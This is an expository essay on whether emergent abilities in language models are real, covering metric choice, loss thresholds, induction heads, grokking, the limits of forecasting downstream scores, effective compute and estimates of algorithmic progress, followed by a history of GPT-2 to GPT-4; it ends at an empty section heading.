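Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four versions of GPT-3, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers jumped sharply as the models grew. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to correct each answer, performance improved steadily. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance.

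Schaeffer and colleagues then checked which metrics had produced the emergent abilities that others reported on BIG-Bench. Only 4 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics produced any, and two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92%. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability. Both metrics are very common, so the 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. Google's LaMDA models provide better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, the jump disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

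Finally, they created emergent abilities on purpose. Image models usually improve smoothly, and nobody had reported sudden jumps in them. The researchers trained small networks to classify handwritten characters and gave credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly. A new "ability" appeared abruptly as the networks grew.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved even while the scores stayed flat. But they doubted that all-or-nothing scoring fully explained the jumps, because on three BIG-Bench tasks where the model writes out its answer, the jump also appeared under metrics that give partial credit. Two of these, BLEU and ROUGE, compare the answer's wording with a reference answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which a slight rise in errors per token makes both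 scores fall sharply, so a metric can give partial credit and still exaggerate a jump.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, published an article on the paper with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The paper doesn't support that conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether language models can have emergent abilities, and claimed only that some of the reported ones seem to be products of the analysis.

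### When only the whole answer counts

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, replies that the jump in fully correct answers is a real change in what the model is good for, even if it came from steady improvement in each token. A person who uses a model to add up invoices, for example, has no use for a total with one wrong digit. The paper adds that researchers may be choosing the smooth measure only after seeing an ability emerge on the measure that people cared about.

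The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) raises the question of whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer measure shows steady progress. The answer depends on the purpose of the measurement. The finer measure is better for finding out whether something inside the model changed abruptly, but the success rate on the whole task is needed to find out when the model becomes useful or dangerous.

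A model with 0.99 accuracy per token gets a 300-token answer fully right only 5% of the time. At 0.999 it does so 74% of the time, the same rate as for a 30-token answer at 0.99. Cutting the error rate by a factor of ten therefore lets the model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. This calculation ignores that real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes, but small gains in reliability may still make whole classes of longer tasks feasible.

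*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, points out that averaging scores on easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent threshold by hiding smoother progress within each group. It proposes that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the questions included, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind the emergence.

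### Abilities that appear at the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained after at least the first of these checks. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They tested each model on 12 sets of questions about every 43 billion tokens and plotted the scores against loss instead of size. The points for all three models fell on the same curves. At a given loss, a small model trained on a lot of text did about as well as a large one trained on less. The same held for 28 more models of various sizes that they trained from scratch.

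On eight of the test sets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to climb. The four were MMLU, a Chinese equivalent called C-Eval, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese. It is surprising that tests in different languages, with different types of question, share a threshold. The researchers suggest that these four are harder than the rest, and that models had to get good enough at prediction before they could score above chance on them.

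The thresholds on MMLU and C-Eval remained when Du and colleagues switched to continuous metrics. The probability a model assigned to the correct option stayed flat above a loss of 2.2 and rose below it. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explain why this didn't mean the model was learning the answers. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question does best by giving each option a probability of 0.25, for a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong has a much higher score, which can fall to 0.75 just because the model becomes less confident.

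This may weaken the evidence from the LaMDA experiment described above. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three emergent multiple-choice tasks. Some of the smooth improvement in the Brier score could therefore reflect models becoming better calibrated about their uncertainty before they learned the answers.

A loss threshold also helps explain why abilities emerge at different sizes in different model families. A smaller model trained on more text can reach the threshold first. For example, Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

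The 2.2 threshold applies only to the researchers' data and tokenizer, and they found it by looking at models that had already passed it. They also warn that more scale may not bring further thresholds. Scores rose gradually past the threshold, so the abilities did not appear suddenly, even though they were hard to foresee.

Chance, as well as scale, can affect whether a model gains an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point. On longer sums, the models' results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. If large models behave the same way, a developer who trains one only once can't be sure whether it failed a task because it was too small or because of its random starting point.

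### Induction heads

Some new abilities do come with a new mechanism inside the model. The best-studied example in language models is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Katherine Blodgett" appears in a story and "Katherine" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Blodgett" next, even if that name was never in the training data.

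A transformer does this with attention heads, components that look back over earlier tokens and copy information from them. It takes two heads, in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer records at each position which token came just before. At "Blodgett", it records "Katherine".
2. When the model reaches the second "Katherine", a head in a later layer searches for positions whose record matches the current token. It finds "Blodgett" and copies it as the prediction.

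The second head is useless until the first one works, which helps to explain why the ability appears suddenly.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and that models become much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text, in the same period. The researchers measured this improvement by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. Models with only one layer can't form induction heads, which are a two-step mechanism, and they showed no such change.

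They also checked for other causes. The change didn't coincide with any planned adjustment to the training settings, and it developed in the same way when they trained small models on different data. They then compared the model's predictions for individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The later model did better where a sequence repeated, but worse where a token that had appeared earlier was followed by a different one. A mechanism that copies whatever followed a token last time would be expected to produce this pattern.

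This is still a correlation, but experiments on smaller networks come closer to showing the cause. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a two-layer transformer was given two labelled examples and had to label a new item that matched one of them. At first it learned only to pick one of the two labels at random. Then its loss suddenly fell almost to zero, and its accuracy rose to 99.99%. The gap between each head's attention to the correct label and its attention to the wrong one grew as the loss fell. Cutting the first layer's direct connection to the output afterwards lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the second-layer heads were producing the answers.

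*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a similar network to 19 adjustable quantities. Only three grew large during training, and together they make up an induction head. When the researchers let only these three change, the mechanism still formed, and slightly faster. So the drop in loss came from the new mechanism, at least in this very simple model.

Some researchers think in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt, could explain many other emergent abilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes the view that larger models are mainly better at this, and that their apparently separate new skills result from it. If so, a single internal change could produce jumps on many tests.

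### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples perfectly. Researchers usually study it with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 70 + 60 gives 17, because 130 is one full turn plus 17. The network trains on some of the 12,769 possible sums and is tested on the rest. It soon gets every training sum right but still fails on almost all the others, as if it had memorised a table. Many thousands of training steps later, its accuracy on the unseen sums rises sharply to nearly 100%.

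In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what a small transformer had learned. The network represents each number as a rotation, so 70 is 70/113 of a full turn and 60 is 60/113. It combines the two rotations using standard trigonometric identities to get 130/113 of a turn, which is the same position on the circle as 17/113, and reads off 17. Neighbouring answers on one circle are only about three degrees apart, so the network uses several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that Nanda and colleagues found three to eight such speeds.

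Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it the network had built at each point in training. They did this by removing either the rotations or everything else from its calculations and testing what remained. Training went through three phases:

1. **Memorisation.** The network learns the answers to its training sums.
2. **Circuit formation.** The rotation mechanism gradually grows stronger, but the memorised answers still interfere with it, so accuracy on unseen sums stays low.
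3. **Cleanup.** The network loses the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen sums rises sharply.

Weight decay, the setting that pulls parameters towards zero, drives the last phase because memorising many separate answers takes larger parameters than learning one general rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) supports this account, finding that weight decay removes the rotation speeds the network doesn't need. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) also stresses that the parts of the general method are in place before the score jumps.

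During grokking, the network went from looking up answers to calculating them. This was a qualitative change in mechanism, but the network built the new method gradually, and its score on unseen sums showed the change only near the end. Neither the network nor its data grew, so the only increase in scale was more training steps. Scale did not determine which mechanism the network learned, since other researchers found that changing the training settings could lead to a qualitatively different way of doing the same sums.

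It isn't clear how much of this applies to large language models, which usually train on far too much text to memorise. Du and colleagues suggest that a model might master one pattern in its data, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss another hypothesis, that text contains a huge number of small, separate skills and larger models have room for more of them. If a model acquires each skill suddenly but at a different time, its average loss still falls smoothly, but it can't solve a task that needs five of the skills until it has all five.

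The evidence from ordinary language models is still limited. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length and variety of the words a small model produced, changed abruptly at the same point in training. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. According to the review, it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a new mechanism.

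### Why task scores are hard to forecast from loss

A smooth curve is not always predictable. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined the simplest kind of test, multiple-choice questions, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. The study started with the log-probability each model gave to the correct answer and traced the calculations that turn it into a score.

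On a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI), the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Dividing the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options offered reduced that share to about 40%. Scoring the result as right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

Predicting a model's multiple-choice score requires predicting the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 and the most likely wrong option 0.06, so it picks the correct answer. A larger model gives the correct answer 0.20, but it has also learned enough about the subject that the wrong option seems plausible, and gives it 0.25. The larger model's loss on the correct answer is lower, at 1.61 instead of 2.30, yet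 it gets the question wrong.

Switching to a continuous metric, as the 2023 paper proposed, can remove the appearance of a jump without making the score easy to forecast. The Brier score is continuous, but it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options, and it was about as hard to predict as the correct answer's share of the probability.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie and colleagues (2025) examined a wider range of tests. On many of them, scores rose and then fell, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. Even when the training and validation data stayed the same, scores usually didn't follow a predictable scaling law. A task that scaled predictably in one setup sometimes didn't in another. The researchers used models from only two earlier studies, and they acknowledge that better methods of measurement may help. For now, a developer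 can't assume that a task follows a scaling law without testing it.

A scaling law can also change slope. Genewein and colleagues regard scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range but note that simple ones sometimes break down. One proposed explanation of emergent abilities is that one power law gives way to another at such a break. Researchers can't predict where the break will be from models that came before it.

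### Forecasts that work

Averaging scores over dozens of tests gives a clearer trend than any single test, but it doesn't show which tasks a model will be able to do. For a task with short, checkable answers, developers can also run small models thousands of times to measure success rates far below 1%. They can then extrapolate from rates that would otherwise have been recorded as zero.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training, called fine-tuning, on the task they wanted to predict. Fine-tuning makes the ability appear in weaker models, and training on more examples makes it appear in weaker models still. The researchers measured how the point of emergence moves with the number of examples, then extended that trend back to almost no examples to estimate where a model without fine-tuning would acquire the ability. In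 some cases, this correctly predicted whether models with up to four times the compute would have it.

A fourfold increase is small compared with the roughly 70-fold increases between early GPT generations. The method also needs a test and training examples for each ability, so it can't predict an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates what the best models achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. The researchers fitted an S-shaped upper boundary to the scores of about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated attainable score is 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of a mathematics test. The researchers then fitted boundaries to earlier models and checked them against later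 ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the boundary was within two percentage points of what the fit implied.

Mathematical reasoning was an exception. Its boundary kept advancing, so later models scored higher with the same pretraining compute, and a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. The forecasts work best where better methods no longer raise the scores possible with a given amount of compute.

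### Scale as an unforeseen cause

The failed forecasts count against the predictive reading of the scaling explanation, but scale may still have caused the abilities that nobody foresaw.

Wei and colleagues report some evidence against the view that reaching a certain scale is generally what causes an ability to appear. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, but Google's PaLM with 62 billion did better, even though it also used less training compute than either. Better data and changes to the design may explain this, though nobody has tested each difference separately. Fine-tuning models to follow instructions seemed at first to work only at about 68 billion parameters, but other researchers later got it to work at 11 billion with a different design. An ability may therefore need much less scale under one method than under another.

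But new methods can also depend on scale. Chain-of-thought prompting uses examples to show a model how to reason step by step. In Google's experiments, it did better than ordinary prompting only in models with about 100 billion parameters.

The clearest case for the causal and sufficiency readings is a test called Word in Context, where a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected its design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM at 62 and 540 billion parameters, using the same one-directional approach as GPT-3 and 780 billion tokens for each model. The larger model scored well above the smaller one and above chance. For this task, scaling up the existing method was enough to produce an ability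 that no scaling law had forecast.

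## Counting better methods as extra compute

Developers rarely scale up a method without also improving it, so most steps in AI capability combine more compute with better methods. Researchers measure both on one scale by expressing each improvement in method as the compute it saves. If a new method matches an old result with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it can get results that would have taken three times as much compute with the old method. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this factor, which is three in this example.

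### From a saving to a multiplier

To calculate the multiplier, researchers pick a result, such as a loss or test score, and find how much compute the old and new methods each need to reach it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines the compute-equivalent gain as the old method's compute divided by the new one's. An early example comes from image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular open-source models in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network, had fallen by a factor of 44. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, faster than Moore's law.

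The multiplier then joins the two factors behind physical compute, cheaper hardware and higher spending. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, effective compute grows by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3, or about 11-fold. Logarithms give each factor's share of that growth:

| Factor | Growth per year | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5× | 0.41 | 17% |
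| Spending | 2.5× | 0.92 | 38% |
| Better methods | 3× | 1.10 | 45% |
| Effective compute | 11.25× | 2.42 | 100% |

The total saving is usually easier to measure than its parts. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) offers a guess at the breakdown, with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular chips and 8 from better data.

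### How fast methods improve

The factor of 3 goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which adapted Chinchilla's formula by letting each parameter and each token count for more as the years pass:

N_eff = N × e^(g × t) and D_eff = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are growth rates that the researchers fitted to data on hundreds of language models. The formula assumes that the quality of a method depends only on its date, so every company has equally good methods in any given year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this assumption clearly false. It cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

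Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale (the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index), then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

The slope k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the method. Each of three families of Meta's Llama models used one training recipe, so comparing models of different sizes within a family gives an estimate of k. These estimates averaged 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

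The result is very sensitive to k. The two older Llama families imply 4-fold and 5-fold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold, and the researchers could not explain the difference. With a lower k, compute accounts for less of the observed progress and better methods account for more.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate by tracking the model that reached each capability level with the least training compute so far. Such models often come out after frontier models and can learn from the outputs of stronger models. Some also reason at length before answering, which uses inference compute that the calculation leaves out.

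| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | pretraining | about 3× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | models with the best methods at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI, best guess in February 2026 | all training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI | cheapest model at each capability level | about 60× | – |

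With physical compute growing 3.75-fold a year, Epoch AI's range implies that better methods account for between 34% and 75% of the growth in effective compute. The 45% in the first table is one value in this wide range.

### Whether the factors can be multiplied

Multiplying the factors is valid only if they measure separate things, and they sometimes overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical company whose chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, delays in the connections between them lower the figure to 40%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. Recording this repair as a 1.5-fold improvement in method would count the same gain twice, because the company is only as efficient as before and the count of physical compute already includes the new chips.

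Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with about 3% of BERT's training compute. DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, so counting only DistilBERT's own training compute makes the compute used to train BERT look like an improvement in method. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

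Improvements can also overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing one component of a small language model at a time and measuring the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

### Gains that grow with scale

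A single multiplier is also accurate only if a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, such a method shifts the line sideways. If a method makes the line steeper, its saving grows with compute, and a multiplier measured at one scale is wrong at another. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* had already sorted algorithms into these two types, but it tested only those its researchers had the resources to implement.

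Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They trained both at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

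They also trained Transformers without four of the main improvements made since 2017. These models were somewhat less efficient, but the gap hardly changed with scale.

The second scale-dependent change was Chinchilla's correction to Kaplan's advice on model size. Following Kaplan's ratio of parameters to data wasted little compute at the sizes his team tested, but more and more as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting it using the published formulas.

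They then estimated the total for 2023, at a compute of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's ratio to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct. The total reconstructed gain is smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found for 2012 to 2023. The researchers suggest that better data, better tokenizers and many small improvements may account for the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same changes may give only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years.

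A one-time invention can look like steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a hypothetical case in which switching to Transformers saves ten times as much at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale. If developers had switched in 2018 and then only scaled up, the usual calculation would still show methods improving tenfold over those seven years.

The measured rate also depends on the baseline model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero. Forethought cites two studies that found larger and growing gains for mixture-of-experts models, about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other.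 If these studies are right, even more of the progress depends on scale.

The evidence for these numbers is weaker than the table suggests. Epoch AI, discussing an earlier version of the paper, objected that the experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs and 10¹⁸ for Transformers, so the frontier figures required extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's ratio before Chinchilla.

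If the general pattern holds, it supports the causal reading of the scaling explanation, because much of the Transformer's benefit appeared only as compute grew. It also counts against the sufficiency reading, because a developer who had kept the LSTM and added compute would have fallen further behind each year. And it would mean that the 45% share for better methods can't be separated cleanly from the shares for hardware and spending, since part of the gain required both the invention and the compute.

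### Algorithms that wait for compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats Gundlach's result as conclusive evidence against the usual formula, C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Since nobody can observe A directly, researchers calculate it as C / T. Economists estimate productivity in much the same way, as the part of output growth that more labour and capital don't explain.

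In an appendix, the paper considers an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose T is 100 units and A is 10, so C is 1,000. Raising A to 100 raises C to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds nothing, because T is now the smaller of the two. If T then grows tenfold to 1,000, C grows a hundredfold to 1,000,000.

C / T rose from 100 to 1,000 during that last step even though nobody invented anything, so the usual calculation would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The formula is an illustration that the paper does not fit to data, but it shows how wrong the usual calculation could be.

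Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for Gundlach's finding. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because the industry was heading there. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past gains could then understate what better algorithms can do with a fixed supply of chips.

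Scale-dependence matters for forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that it makes these forecasts too high but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, against their own recent methods. Those methods already include the Transformer, so its growing lead over the LSTM would not count toward the progress that companies measure.

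He illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the apparent gain from better methods is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company should also train a model with the 2026 methods on the old budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match this smaller-budget model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

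With these numbers, the correction reduces the logarithmic gain by about a quarter, far less than the correction to a comparison with LSTMs. Only the companies have the data needed to check whether real corrections are this small, and Davidson asks them to publish it. His argument doesn't change the older estimates, because they cover a period that includes the arrival of the Transformer.

### Better data against better models

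Some recent progress is hard to explain by scale-dependence. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. Gundlach and colleagues had not tested the effect of data. Models trained on different datasets are hard to compare by loss, because loss depends on the text.

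Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, avoided the problem by comparing test scores. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest drew on the whole web and used a trained classifier to select text likely to improve a model. They then trained models using different combinations of old and new recipes and datasets, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

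At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made compute 12.0 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were nearly independent, since adding a data effect and a model effect accounted for 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the two gains therefore seems reasonable here, and gives a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. This is below the usual estimate of 3-fold, as expected at a small scale if some gains grow with compute.

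The result may not carry over to large models. Poor text wastes much of a small model's limited capacity, but a large model has room to learn from worse text too. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that a large model has to be trained on the same passages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until unfiltered text works best.

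Better models may matter more at large scale for the opposite reason. Patel and Han point out that much architecture research went into making large training runs possible, for example by preventing numerical failures or reducing memory use. These inventions save little compute in a small run that would have worked without them. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about small models, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could shrink or even reverse at the frontier.

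Patel and Han also left out synthetic data (text that AI models write for training other models), which the companies use widely. The newest dataset was selected to improve performance, so its advantage could be larger on the benchmarks than on other tasks.

### When the explanation cannot fail

The most serious problem with effective compute is that it can make the scaling explanation true by definition. Suppose a new model scores half a unit higher on Ho and colleagues' capability scale than an old one trained with the same compute. In their formula, the difference is an increase in b, the quality of the method, equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.5 / 0.168), or about 20. One could then say that capability rose because effective compute rose 20-fold, whatever the developer had changed. No score could disprove this explanation, because the multiplier is calculated from the score.

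Reasoning models are an obvious example for anyone who thinks new methods produce the big steps, but counting their gains as effective compute makes them further evidence for scaling. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about ten times as much pretraining compute.

The scaling explanation originally attributed AI progress to growth in model size, data and computing speed. Once it includes a multiplier for every other improvement, it amounts to the claim that AI gets better when developers use more resources or better methods, which hardly anyone disputes. Effective compute is still useful for estimating things such as how soon a smaller company could afford to match today's best model, but it is a mistake to treat it as a cause of progress.

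Some improvements can't be expressed as a finite amount of extra compute. For example, the fix that raised the ceiling on success rates in Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments made possible results that the old method couldn't reach with any amount of compute. The choice of performance target can therefore determine how much progress is credited to better algorithms. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early methods soon reach it with more compute, while a hard target can make better algorithms account for almost all of the progress.

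### Making the claim testable again

Researchers could test the claim by measuring the multiplier before they see the result it is meant to explain. They would compare an old and a new method at several modest scales, fit the multiplier as a function of compute, and use that fit to predict the capability of a much larger model. If the prediction failed, they could not recalculate the multiplier to match the result. They would also have to name the old method and the range of compute in advance, since Gundlach's results show that both affect the multiplier.

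A company could also test the causal and sufficiency readings together by training four models: the old method on the old budget, the old method on the new budget, the new method on the old budget, and the new method on the new budget. If only the last model shows the step in capability, neither change was enough by itself, and dividing the credit into percentages would hide that. Davidson's corrected calculation already requires the run with the new method on the old budget.

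The idea of effective compute also implies that two models with the same amount of it will have similar abilities, whether they reached that amount through more chips or better methods. Ho and colleagues found that a single scale of ability did not fit every result. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on one that involved images. If models with equal effective compute consistently had different abilities, effective compute alone would not be enough to explain a step in capability.

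A forecast fixed in advance can be proved wrong even if it includes no theory of what drives progress. Ho and colleagues extended the capability trend from September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, probably because reasoning models arrived. A later calculation could count that error as extra effective compute, but the original forecast would still have been too low.

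## What separated one model generation from the next

No company has published the four training runs that would show whether a step came from more compute, better methods or both. The next best evidence is the history of the models, which shows roughly how much compute rose at each step, what else changed and what the new model could do. This history has gaps because OpenAI stopped publishing the size and training data of its main models after GPT-3.

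### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

Of the successive GPT models, GPT-3 (2020) comes closest to being just a larger version of its predecessor, GPT-2 (2019). The two had nearly the same design, but the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Toby Ord estimates that this was about 70 times the compute used to train GPT-2.

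In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki describes GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. OpenAI's own tests suggest that this ability came mostly from size. It trained eight versions of GPT-3 on the same text. With examples in the prompt, the 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit additions right only about half the time, while the 175-billion-parameter version almost always got them right. The two versions used the same method at different scales, so the result directly supports the sufficiency reading.

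Scaling works less well as a way to predict capabilities. The scaling law that OpenAI had published earlier in 2020 predicted that a larger model would have a lower loss, but it could not be used to predict which tasks the model would learn to do.

GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, came next. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, GPT-3 had been available for more than two years without becoming a popular chatbot. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Meanwhile, OpenAI had used people's ratings of its models' answers to train them to follow instructions. Fluent conversation therefore depended on post-training as well as a good base model.

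Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 (2023) took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 63 times as much as GPT-3. GPT-4's size is unknown, but if it was trained on 13 trillion tokens, as Our World in Data estimates, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token implies that it used about 260 billion parameters for each token, only 1.5 times as many as GPT-3. (The whole model may be much larger if it is a mixture of experts.) By these estimates, most of the extra compute went into training on 43 times as much text.

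OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. These forecasts are the best evidence from any model generation that scaling can predict the next model's capabilities, though they cover only loss and a skill that OpenAI had chosen to track.

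GPT-3's method probably would not have produced GPT-4, even with 63 times the compute. Following the advice of 2020, OpenAI would have put most of that compute into a far larger model and much less into training on more text, which DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments later showed to be wasteful. More compute was very likely necessary for GPT-4, but OpenAI has disclosed too little about its methods for outsiders to say how much those methods contributed.

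### OpenAI's loss series and the capabilities index

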